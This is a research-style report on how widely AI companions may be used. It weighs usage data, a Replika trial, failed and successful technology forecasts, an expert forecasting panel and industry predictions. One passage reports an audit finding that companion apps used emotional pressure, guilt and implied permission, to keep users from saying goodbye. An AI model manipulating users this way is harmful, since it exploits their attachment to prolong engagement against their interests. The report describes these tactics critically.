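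The number of very heavy users is less clear. Maheux and colleagues warn of a small group who use AI for over 40 minutes a day, but they got that figure by adding three standard deviations to an average, not by counting the users above it. In data this skewed, the calculation shows that some people use AI far more than the rest, but not how many.

All these times underestimate screen time. For most apps, the software recorded only active typing, so it missed time spent reading replies, and it missed voice and web browser use altogether. The undercount may be larger for companion users than for people who want help with homework, because companion users read long replies written in character. The families had also chosen to monitor their children's phones, which may discourage use.

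The published minutes cover all generative AI apps together, so we can't tell from them how long anyone spent with a companion. But developers market seven of the 17 most-used apps for companionship, led by PolyBuzz with 172 users and Character.AI with 128. At most 6.5% of the sample had used any of the seven.

### Whether companions are habit-forming

Heavy use by a few could mean that companions hook almost anyone who spends long enough with them, or that they appeal strongly to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. A small experiment suggests the second. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They paid bonuses for regular participation, which they checked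 with screenshots. Both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week.

Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey.

| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on after the trial | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still using it four weeks later | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

The word games were more habit-forming. They were also a tough comparison, because the *New York Times* publishes new puzzles every day and many participants had probably played them before the trial. Some of those 26 people may have been keeping up an old habit.

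For a forecaster, the 9% matters more than the comparison. The trial is fairly close to an ideal test of demand, because it gave companions to people who hadn't asked for one. Most of them used Replika for three weeks and then stopped once they were no longer paid. With only 65 people, the true share who would still be using it could be from about 4% to 19%. Prolific's volunteers also aren't typical of the public, and more of them might keep using a better companion than the free version of Replika.

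Someone with a weaker habit could easily spend more hours with a companion than a Wordle player spends on the game, so the result does not show that companions take up little time. Wordle offers one puzzle a day, which can take five minutes, while a conversation with a companion has no natural end.

Developers also try to prolong those conversations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when people tried to say goodbye. Some characters made users feel guilty for leaving, and others acted as if users needed permission. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general public. De Freitas argues that they work because users want to care for a character that seems distressed, as well as get comfort from it. If so, the tactics should work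 best on people who are already attached, and would increase heavy users' hours more than they would attract new users. Nobody seems to have tested this yet.

According to DatingNews, Sensor Tower found that dating apps retain new users better than companion apps do in the early stages, even though Americans spend two and a half times as many hours on companion apps. The people who keep using companion apps must therefore spend a lot of time on them.

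### A fixed day

The number of users and revenue can grow for years, but each person has only 24 hours a day to spend. People worldwide spent 5.3 trillion hours on mobile apps in 2025, nearly 2.5 trillion of them on social media, according to Sensor Tower's *Boosted by Gen-AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps than Games* (2026). That is about 3.6 hours a day per mobile user, according to Advanced Television. Total time on apps grew by only 3.8% in a year, while time on generative AI apps rose to 3.6 times its 2024 level.

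Time on social media and generative AI apps grew together. The 3.8% rise in app time is about 194 billion hours. EMARKETER's *GenAI was 2025's fastest-rising app category* (2026) reports that social media added 108 billion hours and generative AI about 30 billion. Time on mobile games also rose slightly. Some of the new app time came from web browsing. Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) reports that time on websites fell by nearly 5% to 1.6 trillion hours, a drop of about 80 billion.

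AI companions are still small enough to grow without taking time from other things. Time on companion apps grew by about 0.3 minutes a day per American adult over the year to early 2026. Total app time in the US rose by 4% in 2025, which would be about 8 minutes a day if Americans use their phones as much as the global average. The limit on people's time would matter if companions approached the scale of social media. Ninety minutes a day would be about two-fifths of the time people now spend on apps, so people would have to spend less time on other apps or activities.

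New media have tended to take time first from older media that served a similar purpose. Television took much of its audience from radio and the cinema. American time diaries show young men spending more of their free time on video games and other recreational computer use from the mid-2000s. If AI companions follow this pattern, they would compete mainly with games, streaming and scrolling, and perhaps with messaging friends. Apptopia suggested in 2025 that Character.AI was already affecting Netflix's users, though people who discover a new app may watch less for other reasons.

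The evidence that AI companions are taking time from dating apps is weak. Dating apps lost 50 million hours a quarter while companions gained 125 million, so at least 75 million of the new hours came from elsewhere. The share of adults using dating apps held steady between 2024 and 2026, which suggests that the lost hours come more from people spending less time on each app than from people abandoning dating for chatbots. In Sensor Tower's survey, only 12% of 18- to 24-year-olds had used a companion app in the past three months, and about a third of those said they wanted real companionship from it.

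It is harder to tell whether companions displace time with other people. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships over three weeks, but participants used the companion for ten minutes a day, which is unlikely to displace much. The effects could be quite different for someone who spends three hours a day with a companion, and researchers can't easily assign people to do that in a trial.

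The limit may also apply less strictly to companions, because people can use them while doing something else. De Freitas describes an interview study in which some Replika users kept the app open while they worked. Voice would make this easier, as it did for radio, and time spent with companions could then rise without an equal fall in time spent on anything else. An analytics firm that counts every minute an app is open would overstate how much attention those users gave it.

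### Closer to games than to social media

The time people spend with AI companions looks most like the time they spend on video games. On any given day, only a small minority of Americans play games, but those who do often play for a couple of hours. Companion apps also have few daily users and long sessions.

Time on social media is spread across far more people. The average of more than 90 minutes a day covers all mobile users, not only enthusiasts. Dating apps have fewer users, who spend less time on them. If 6% of American adults use them, 280 million hours a quarter comes to about 12 minutes a day per user, and many of those users will have left within a year. Use of ChatGPT for companionship may be closer to that of dating apps, with short conversations at difficult moments.

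This concentration makes it risky to forecast total hours by multiplying current minutes per user by the expected number of users. The heaviest users were probably among the first to look for a companion, and later users are likely to be less keen. Suppose that 2% of adults now spend 87 minutes a day on companion apps, and that another 8% join who spend only 7 minutes, as the average ChatGPT user does. The number of users would grow fivefold, but total hours would rise by only about a third.

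The median expert forecast of 30% daily use by 2040 could therefore mean very different amounts of time. If new users spent 7 minutes a day with companions, the average across all adults would be about 4 minutes. If all daily users spent 80 minutes, as Character.AI's users did, the average would be 24 minutes, still only about a quarter of the time people now spend on social media.

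## How often forecasts of this kind have failed

The median expert's forecast of 30% daily use by 2040 is one of many predictions since the 1960s that the public would take up a new way of socialising. Most of the famous ones were far too high, though a few were far too low.

### Picturephone

In 1970, AT&T launched Picturephone in Pittsburgh, adding a camera and a five-inch screen to the desk telephone. A year earlier, Julius Molnar, executive vice president of Bell Labs, had predicted in the laboratory's *The Picture of the Future* that Picturephone would "displace today's means of communication" before the end of the century. He also expected it to replace many shopping and business trips, and so reduce the need for dense cities.

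AT&T aimed for 100,000 Picturephone subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. (Digital Trends gives the 1975 target as 50,000 sets in 25 cities.) A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. Sales in Chicago peaked at 453, according to NYU's *The Picturephone Mod II*, and AT&T gave up in 1973.

Before selling the product, AT&T tested it in 1969 by placing 41 sets in the offices of Westinghouse, an electrical manufacturer. Bell Labs described the users' acceptance as "enthusiastic". But those users were office workers whose colleagues had sets too. Paying customers had to pay $160 a month, more than a typical American rent at the time, for a device on which they could see only a few dozen other people.

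Noll, in *Anatomy of a failure*, concluded that neither technology nor cost had much to do with Picturephone's failure, because most customers had little need to see the person they were talking to. But the service cost $160 a month, so it is hard to rule out price as a major cause. AT&T's cheaper colour videophone also flopped in 1992, which supports Noll, but video calls became ordinary once they were free on phones and laptops that people already owned. When internet video was still a niche, a writer in *Invention & Technology* joked that Picturephone was the technology of the future and always would be, but that forecast also proved wrong.

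An AI companion is useful even if nobody else has one, so the Westinghouse trial is the more relevant part of the story. It shows that enthusiasm among people who were given a product can be a poor predictor of demand among people who have to choose it.

### Virtual worlds, headsets and robots

In April 2007 the research firm Gartner predicted that 80% of active internet users would have a "second life" in a virtual world by the end of 2011. Walk (2007) noted in *Gartner Gets an Avatar* that the headline did not necessarily mean the product called Second Life. The forecast also covered Fortune 500 companies, according to The Media Leader's *80% Of Active Internet Users To Have Virtual Lives*. Others soon used the number as evidence, including Elon University in the overview of a survey of experts.

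Two years later, Pew found that only 4% of online American adults visited virtual worlds, so the headline forecast was far off, at least for the United States. But Writers Write's *Gartner Says 50 Million in Virtual Worlds by 2011* (2007) cites an article that put the forecast at 50 to 60 million people. More than a billion people were online by then, so "active" users would have to mean roughly one internet user in twenty. On that reading, the forecast might have come true if children's games such as Club Penguin count.

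Fifteen years after its earlier forecast, Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse for work, shopping, education, socialising or entertainment. It defined the metaverse as a persistent, shared virtual space that no single company would own and that people could use on any device from a tablet to a headset.

If a quarter of the world's population, about two billion people, each spent an hour a day in the kind of single shared space Gartner described, the total would be roughly 750 billion hours a year, or 30% of the time that people spent on social media apps in 2025. Nothing close to that has happened. No such space exists, and Roblox, a games platform that is probably the largest loose equivalent, had only about 150 million daily users in late 2025, under 2% of the world's population.

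Virtual reality headsets have sold in the millions, but few owners seem to use them regularly. In a 2023 survey of American teenagers by the investment bank Piper Sandler, 29% owned a headset, but only 4% of those owners, or about 1% of all the teenagers, used it daily. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2017 that he wanted a billion people in virtual reality, but he gave no date, so nobody can score that as a forecast.

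Home robots did worse. In his 2007 essay "A Robot in Every Home", Bill Gates noted that South Korea's government hoped to reach that goal by 2013. South Korea missed the goal, unless perhaps robot vacuum cleaners count, and they don't provide companionship. Jibo, a talking tabletop robot sold as a family companion, reached customers in late 2017, and the company behind it failed about a year later.

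### Forecasts that were too low

The standard example of an underestimate is a McKinsey forecast for AT&T in the early 1980s. According to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, McKinsey predicted that the US would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000, and the actual figure was 109 million. The newsletter *So What?* tells the same story but describes the forecast as covering the whole world market. Neither cites the McKinsey report, and no copy seems to be public, so the exact number may be partly legend.

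The growth that the story illustrates was real. *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology*, a Clinton White House report from 2000, reported more than 100 million American subscribers that year and projected over 600 million worldwide by the end of the year. If McKinsey did forecast 900,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of more than 100 for the US, or more than 600 for the world.

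A careful analyst could have made that mistake. *So What?* reports that McKinsey pointed to heavy handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high prices, and at the time all of those were good reasons not to own a mobile phone. The forecast would have been sensible if phones had stayed as they were. Any low forecast for AI companions based on how people feel about the chatbots of 2026 has the same weakness.

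### The Princeton forecast of Facebook's collapse

In January 2014, two Princeton engineering students predicted that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, treated a social network as a disease. Their model divides the population into S, people who might join; I, current users, who are "infected"; and R, people who have left or who refuse to join. With each group written as a share of the population:

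- Rate at which people join = β × S × I
- Rate at which people leave = ν × I × R

In Cannarella and Spechler's model, people join a network through contact with its users, much like imitation in the Bass model. In the standard disease model, infected people recover at a fixed rate, regardless of their contact with others. Cannarella and Spechler made leaving contagious as well, reasoning that people lose interest in a network when their friends do.

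They had no access to user numbers, so they used Google searches for each network's name instead. The model closely matched the rise and fall in searches for MySpace, with a squared error about 75% lower than the standard disease model's. However, it also had one more adjustable number, which would improve almost any fit. They then fitted the model to searches for Facebook, which had begun to decline in 2013, and extended the curve into the future.

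The forecast depended on that one year of decline. Cannarella and Spechler acknowledged that the data through 2012 would also have fitted a Facebook that stayed the same size forever. Searches for Facebook had jumped by about 20% in one week in October 2012. They attributed the jump to a change at Google and scaled down every later figure by a fifth.

Their results show that the data constrained the model only loosely. The table gives the best fit and the two curves they used as bounds, whose squared errors are up to 15% higher than the best fit's.

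| Curve | Share of people immune at the start | Squared error | Facebook falls to 20% of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 1 in a billion | 1,530 | July 2014 |
| Best fit | 2 in a million | 1,340 | January 2015 |
| Latest | 410 in a million | 1,540 | February 2016 |

The earliest and latest curves fit almost equally well, even though their immune shares differ by a factor of nearly 400,000. The dates are not a confidence interval, because the 15% cut-off was arbitrary. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 2015 to 2017, which is later than the range its curves gave.

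Three Facebook data scientists replied within a week with a parody. Language Log's *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)* recounts how they used search trends to predict that Princeton would lose half its students by 2018 and all of them by 2021, and that the world would run out of air by 2060. The Register's *Facebook debunks Princeton's STUDY OF DOOM in epic comeback* (2014) quotes them as saying they did not really expect Princeton or the world's air to disappear.

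The parody fairly criticized the use of search data, but it contained no figures on how much people were using Facebook, as Bauckhage and Kersting (2014) pointed out in *Strong Regularities in Growth and Decline of Popularity of Social Media Services*. They also defended search data, arguing that over a quarter of all queries come from people trying to reach a particular website. But people who open an app on a phone don't search for it first. *Modeling Website Popularity Competition in the Attention-Activity Marketplace* (Ribeiro and Faloutsos, 2014) reports that web measurements put Facebook's daily reach at 45% of internet users, probably mostly in the US and Canada, while the company's own count for those two countries, which included phones, was 60%. The web measurements therefore missed a quarter of its daily users.

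Facebook's share of American adults rose during the years when it was supposed to collapse. Poor data were only part of the problem. If even one person is immune to joining at the start, the model always predicts that leaving will spread until everyone has left. Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam (2016) proved this in *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks*. They then changed one assumption, letting people who had left become open to joining again at a rate α. In this version, the share of the population using the network settles at α/ν, where ν is the rate at which leaving spreads. With ν at 0.03, the network keeps half the population if α is 0.015 and nobody if α is zero. The two models' curves are practically identical during the growth phase, so data on Facebook's rise could not have shown which model was right.

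MySpace was also a poor comparison. In Ribeiro and Faloutsos's activity records for 250,000 MySpace users, sign-ups were already falling by mid-2007, when only about 3% of internet users visited Facebook daily. MySpace's audience then held fairly steady until July 2008, when daily use of MySpace, Hi5, Friendster and Multiply dropped together. Facebook had just introduced a redesign built around its news feed, and people who belonged to several networks apparently began spending more of their time there. MySpace had therefore run out of new members and then lost existing ones to a rival, whereas Facebook in 2014 had far more members and no rival was taking them in the same way. The journalist Will Oremus, whom Language Log cites, called the error the "Myspace fallacy" because the model's conclusion that Facebook is like MySpace was already one of its assumptions.

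Anyone who assumes that AI companions will spread as Facebook did makes the same mistake in the opposite direction. Using Facebook as the only precedent assumes mass adoption from the start, so the growth curve can only estimate when it will happen.

Using more precedents would not have been enough to forecast Facebook's use correctly. Bauckhage and Kersting collected search data on 175 online services in 45 countries, including many that failed. Nearly 90% of the curves had a similar shape, with interest growing for four to six years and then fading, so they expected interest in Facebook to halve by 2017. Searches may have fallen that far, but use did not. Ribeiro had earlier modelled daily visits and correctly predicted that Facebook would hold steady for years.

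This finding is still a useful base rate for individual products, but it is much less informative about a whole category because users move between services.

### What studies of accuracy have found

People repeat famous bad forecasts because they were bad, so they are a biased sample. A few researchers have instead collected forecasts systematically and checked them all.

The accuracy of past technology forecasts varies widely. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" before 2000. According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found that forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 were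 highly accurate, and *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) put their accuracy at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate. Luu, who scored the records of well-known futurists, gave the physicist Michio Kaku a score of 3%.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early, so there is no reason to push every date back automatically.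 Mullins (2018) extended this work by checking at least 400 long-term forecasts.

These findings give some support to asking experts whether AI companions will become common, and less to relying on the year they name. But most such studies measure whether a technology arrived, not how many people chose to use it every day. Bell Labs would have scored well on arrival, because Picturephone worked. AI companions have already arrived, so a forecast about them depends almost entirely on how many people will use them every day. A 76% success rate for forecasts of missiles and sensors is not much of a guide to that.

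### Choosing cases before knowing how they ended

Social media, online dating and video games come to mind as comparisons for AI companions partly because they succeeded, and this survivorship bias inflates estimates of adoption. The share of American adults who use each one daily is about 50% for Facebook, at most 6% for online dating and about 21% for video games. These figures average roughly 26%, near the median expert forecast of 30%. Including Picturephone, virtual worlds, headsets, the metaverse and home robots, each at roughly zero, lowers the average to about 10%.

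That longer list is no more principled than the short one, since it adds failures because they failed. A better approach is to fix a rule that someone could have applied at the time. Suppose a technology qualifies if it offered the public a new way to socialise or have company and if, before anyone knew the outcome, either of these was true:

- A government, a large company's leader or a major research firm had publicly predicted or aimed for mass use.
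- Pew was already measuring its use.

Eight technologies in this report meet the rule. Picturephone, virtual reality headsets, home robots and the metaverse qualify by the first test, social networking, blogging and online dating qualify by the second, and virtual worlds qualify by both. Social networking is the only one that a majority of American adults came to use daily.

One in eight is 12.5%, but eight cases are too few for that figure to be reliable. The last column applies a standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the count so that the estimate from a small sample is never 0% or 100%.

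| Rule | Cases | Majority daily use | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either test | 8 | 1 | 20% |
| Either test, with virtual worlds, headsets and the metaverse counted as one idea | 6 | 1 | 25% |
| Only technologies with a prediction or goal of mass use | 5 | 0 | 14% |
| Only technologies that Pew was measuring | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| Either test, plus mobile phones | 9 | 2 | 27% |
| Only products that work for a lone user: headsets, home robots, virtual pets and video games | 4 | 0 | 17% |

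Every rule in the table is defensible, yet the rate more than doubles from the lowest row to the highest. Public predictions of mass use tend to be about whatever companies are promoting hardest, which may be why that row has no successes. Pew's choices favour things that some people were already doing. Mobile phones, a new way to keep in touch, were the biggest success of all, but they fail the original rule because their best-known early forecast was gloomy. The last row drops that rule and includes virtual pets and video games because of their strong early sales. Its products work most like AI companions, and the most successful of them, video games, stopped at about a fifth of adults.

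Lowering the threshold from a majority to the median expert's 30% changes none of these counts. Social networking and mobile phones passed both thresholds, and nothing else on the list reached even 30%. Most Americans have now made video calls, but that took half a century and different products, and few people make them every day. A more generous judge might still count Picturephone as a success.

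The list is also incomplete. Adding forgotten failures would lower the success rate, while adding successes that nobody predicted, such as text messaging, would raise it. At any of these rates, AI companions are unlikely to reach Facebook's level of daily use, but it remains possible.

### The millions who already use companions

One objection is that AI companions have already passed the point where several of these technologies failed. AT&T placed only a few hundred Picturephones, which Noll said customers had no use for, and Jibo never found a mass market. People clearly do have a use for AI companions. If 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship, that is about 11 million people, and including those who use them for emotional support would bring the total to well over 20 million.

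AI companions already have millions of users, which is a good reason to discard Picturephone and home robots as comparisons. But the activities Pew measured also had millions of users. When Pew surveyed American adults, roughly 3% visited virtual worlds, 8% had tried online dating and about 9% blogged. Only social networking, which 11% used in 2006, was later used daily by most adults. A forecaster who accepts this argument would therefore use the fourth row of the table instead of the first. The rate in the fourth row is higher, but still only one in three.

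Individual products have declined after reaching much larger audiences. MySpace peaked at 75.9 million monthly US visitors in 2008, according to Cannarella and Spechler, and was obscure by 2011. Early growth also misled people about virtual worlds. Walk, who had worked at the company behind Second Life, argued in 2007 that Gartner's 80% forecast was not hyperbole because Gaia Online and Club Penguin were growing so quickly, but their growth was mainly among children and teenagers.

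By 2009 about three-quarters of American adults were online and could open a blog for free in a few minutes, but only about one in eight of them did. About half of American adults already use a chatbot and could start confiding in it for free, but the history of blogging suggests that easy access doesn't guarantee mass adoption.

The remaining difference is how fast the product is improving. Blogs changed little between 2005 and 2009, whereas language models get noticeably better every few months. Forecasts that assume a clumsy product will stay clumsy can be badly wrong, as happened with mobile phones. But improvement does not guarantee frequent use. Virtual reality headsets also became lighter, sharper and far cheaper within a decade, yet most teenagers who own one don't use it on an average day.

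## Published forecasts and how to combine the evidence

The most careful published forecast of AI companion use comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which expects steady growth to a level well short of Facebook's. Executives and investors have predicted much faster growth, often without defining their terms clearly enough for anyone to check the predictions.

### Who made the forecast

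The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. It chose them mainly for their citations or their jobs at leading universities, companies and think tanks, and did not recruit a separate group of experts on friendship or media habits. The other participants were 60 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

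The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took the second survey and about 4% fewer took the third, which included the companion question. Roughly 266 experts therefore probably answered it. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes per question.

The institute asked what proportion of US adults would "self-report using AI for companionship at least once daily" by the start of 2028, 2031 and 2041. It treats the answers as forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040. Panelists could see the AP-NORC poll from July 2025, in which 6% of adults reported daily use.

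| Forecast | Median | Middle half of forecasters | Typical forecaster's own middle range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2027 | 10% | 8% to 15% | 7% to 15% |
| Experts, 2030 | 15% | 10.9% to 25% | 10% to 25% |
| Experts, 2040 | 30% | 16% to 40% | 15% to 45% |
| Public, 2040 | 20% | 11% to 32.3% | 15% to 25% |

The third column shows how much forecasters disagreed with one another, and the last shows how unsure a typical forecaster was. The typical expert gave about a one-in-four chance that daily use in 2040 would be below 15%, and the same chance that it would be above 45%. The typical expert therefore gave less than a one-in-four chance of matching Facebook's 52%. That probability is close to the base rates for earlier technologies. A tenth of the experts gave central forecasts above 60%.

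The experts' medians rise in almost a straight line, by 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year, but individual experts may not expect steady growth. The medians could follow this path even if some experts expect an early plateau and others expect use to take off in the 2030s.

Superforecasters gave answers similar to the experts', but the public expected less growth, and with more confidence. The public usually expects slower AI progress than experts do. But on this question people are partly forecasting their own behaviour, so their lower forecast deserves more weight than it would on a question about mathematics.

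### Which poll will decide

The institute will settle each forecast with a nationally representative poll from the preceding 12 months, so the first eligible poll will come in 2027. The poll must ask whether people use AI at least once a day for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". The AP-NORC question behind the 6% figure was narrower and mentioned only companionship. Pew found that two and a half times as many adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice as for companionship. A pollster who named all four uses could therefore report a large rise even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

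If several polls qualify, the institute will use the most recent reliable one. The choice of poll could affect the result more than several years of growth. In 2027, a poll using AP-NORC's question might find 10%, while one worded like Pew's might find 3%.

If no poll qualifies, the institute will run its own survey of at least 1,000 adults on an online platform such as CloudResearch or Prolific. It plans to weight the results by age, gender, race, region and education, but those weights can't correct for respondents who are unusually keen on technology, as those in Enock and Margetts's Prolific sample were.

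### Whether the forecast is on track

A straight line from 6% in mid-2025 to 10% in mid-2027 passes through 8% in mid-2026. No pollster seems to have asked American adults about daily AI companionship in 2026, so there is no poll to check that figure against.

Pew's finding that only 4% used chatbots for companionship at all isn't comparable with AP-NORC's 6%, so it is weaker evidence against the forecast than it appears. The Elon poll doesn't settle the question either. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* found that 66% of people who use AI daily are companion users, by its broad definition. Pew found that 24% of adults use chatbots daily, so about 16% of adults would be both daily users and companion users. The share who use AI for companionship every day could be anywhere below that, because daily users may not seek company from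 it daily.

The simplest check would be for AP-NORC to repeat its question. A rise from 6% to 10% would be distinguishable from sampling error in two polls of that size.

The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published a new companion forecast since its first. In April and May 2026, it repeated a broader question about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They might also raise their companion forecasts if asked again, but a technology can transform the economy without many people using it as a companion.

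Forecasters of this kind have tended to underestimate what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that on several benchmarks, language models beat the forecasts made in an earlier tournament, and that superforecasters were especially far off. The current panel's median expert also underestimated AI, expecting it to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by 2030. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier.

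This is a reason to discount any low forecast that assumes chatbots won't improve. It is much weaker evidence that people will want chatbots as companions. If better models quickly led to more companionship, it should have grown rapidly in 2026, but unfortunately there is no repeated poll to show whether it did.

### How good the panelists' reasons are

The institute also published the panelists' reasons. The best-supported argument for a high forecast is that companionship will spread through products people already have. Most people who turn to AI for company already use a general chatbot. One panelist expected devices to turn companionship into "a series of micro-interactions throughout the day", which would make daily use easy. But people may not report a brief exchange with their smart glasses as companionship in a survey. Another panelist already had AI in their car, kitchen and glasses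 but didn't use any of it for company.

Loneliness is a less convincing reason. One panelist noted that about half of American adults experience it, and another cited a web page's estimate that chronic loneliness was above 60%. But loneliness was already widespread in 2025, when at most 6% of adults used AI for company every day. If half of adults are lonely and only lonely people use companions, 30% daily use would require three in five lonely adults to use one every day.

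A change over time would be better evidence than a single measurement. ARK Invest's *Is AI Companionship The Next Frontier In Digital Entertainment?* (2024) reports that Americans spent 7.4 waking hours a day alone in 2022, up from 5.3 in 2003. The increase leaves more time that AI companions could fill, but plenty of people are alone without being lonely, and they already have television, games and social media.

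The comparison with Facebook is at best an optimistic scenario. Another panelist reached a similar forecast by imagining holographic or virtual-reality companions that many people can't tell from a human. Such companions might well be more popular, but headsets have a poor record of daily use. Panelists also pointed to young people, a quarter of whom had tried AI companionship by mid-2025. Even if they keep the habit for life, generational replacement would add only about two percentage points by 2040.

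Therapy is a poor comparison for the ceiling one panelist proposed, because many people use companions for entertainment, which they wouldn't see a therapist for. The resulting ceiling of about 25% is not absurd, though, since near-daily video gaming came close to it.

Other sceptics argued that most people would find artificial company unfulfilling. This claim has better evidence, since few of the people whom Guingrich and Graziano paid to try Replika kept using it after the payments ended. In a 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google that Stanford HAI describes, 36% of Americans were not excited at all about using AI for companionship, the largest share in any country surveyed.

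Lack of interest seems more important than stigma, which several panelists mentioned. People who don't use chatbots cite lack of interest far more often. Stigma could still affect the result, because the question is about what people will admit to a pollster. Regulation is unlikely to have much direct effect, since most limits so far protect children and the forecast covers only adults.

### When nobody can agree on the count

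Metaculus' *What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI* (2021) shows how wide a forecast's range can be when there is no agreed measure. The question asked for the largest customer base of a single romantic AI companion before 2025, and 83 people had made forecasts by the time it closed in July 2023. The forecast has a median of 5.84 million customers, a middle range from 1.08 million to 23.6 million, and a 21% chance of more than 30 million, the top of the scale.

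Whether that forecast was good depends on who counts as a customer. ARK Invest reports monthly users for Replika and Character.AI, while Manifold's *Will there be an AI Companion app* cites Replika's registered users. Chen (2021) reports a much larger figure for XiaoIce.

| What is counted | Customers | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's monthly users, June 2021 | 2.5 million | Below the median |
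| Replika's registered users, January 2022 | 10 million | Above the median |
| Character.AI's monthly mobile users, March 2024 | 15 million | Above the median |
| Replika's reported users, August 2024 | Over 30 million | Above the top of the scale |
| XiaoIce's reported users, August 2021 | 660 million | 22 times the top of the scale |

The largest count is 264 times the smallest. It is also unclear whether an app like Character.AI is "romantic" if only some of its users treat it that way. Metaculus resolved the forecasting question as "Ambiguous", so we don't know whether the forecasters were right.

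On another Metaculus question, the median forecast for when most Americans will personally know someone who has dated an AI is October 2032. The question appears alongside *What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI* (MaxR, 2021). Most Americans could know such a person without mass adoption. If 1% of adults had dated an AI and were open about it, someone who knew 70 people would have an even chance of knowing at least one of them.

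A market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, gives a 68% chance that an app that explicitly caters to companionship will have 500 million monthly users before 2035. WhatsApp would not count if it added AI companions. The 68% looks far too high, because Character.AI reached only about 20 million monthly users and most companionship use happens on general chatbots, which seem unlikely to qualify. The market has also attracted little betting, so the figure is weak evidence even of what Manifold's users think.

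### Predictions from people with something to sell

Mark Zuckerberg, whose company puts AI companions in its apps, has argued that there is a large unmet demand for friends. In a 2025 interview quoted by FlowingData (2025), he said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. Fortune (2025) reports his suggestion that AI could become a friend as it gets to know its user.

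The first number appears to be wrong. Quartz traces it to a 2023 Pew study in which 40% of adults had three friends or fewer and 38% had five or more, so the median was four. Wanting more friends is also different from wanting artificial ones, and Zuckerberg said in the same interview that AI would probably not replace in-person connections. The claim includes no date or level of use, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

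In September 2023, while running the chatbot company Inflection AI, Mustafa Suleyman predicted that everyone would have an AI personal assistant within five years, according to Tech Newsday's *DeepMind’s co-founder predicts AI assistants for everyone within 5 years* (2023). In January 2026, as head of Microsoft's AI division, he predicted that everyone would have a personal AI companion within five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Predicts 'Personal AI Companions' For Everyone* (2026). An assistant and a companion may be different products, so he has not necessarily moved the deadline from 2028 to 2031. But having a companion could mean little more than owning a computer with Microsoft's Copilot on it.

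Suleyman has been fairly open about the purpose of these statements. In an essay for *Time*, he described the AI companion as both "a call to action" and a prediction. AP News' *Microsoft's AI division head wants to create a lasting relationship* (2025) quotes him as saying that Microsoft was "trying to land this idea" that everybody would have one. These statements are good evidence of what Microsoft wants to build, but little evidence of how many people will use it for company.

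The forecast from ARK Invest, an investment manager, is easier to examine because ARK published most of the arithmetic. In June 2024, ARK predicted that AI companions would bring in $70 billion to $150 billion a year by 2030, up from $30 million. ARK calls this a fivefold increase, but it is between 2,300-fold and 5,000-fold. ARK calculated the lower figure by multiplying hours by revenue per hour.

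| | At the time of the forecast | 2030, base case |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 15 million | 3 billion |
| Hours a year | 1.2 billion | 700 billion |
| Revenue per hour | $0.03 | $0.10 |
| Revenue a year | $30 million | $70 billion |

ARK reached its forecast of three billion users by assuming that companion use would level off at over 40% of internet users, the average of the ceilings for social media and online gaming. Because both of those succeeded, the assumption has survivorship bias. ARK also argued that companions were spreading about 150% faster than social media and online gaming had in their first six years. But its social media data began in 2008, and it estimated the figures for 1997 to 2007 by extending a fitted curve backwards, so it was comparing counts of companion users with estimates of early social media use.

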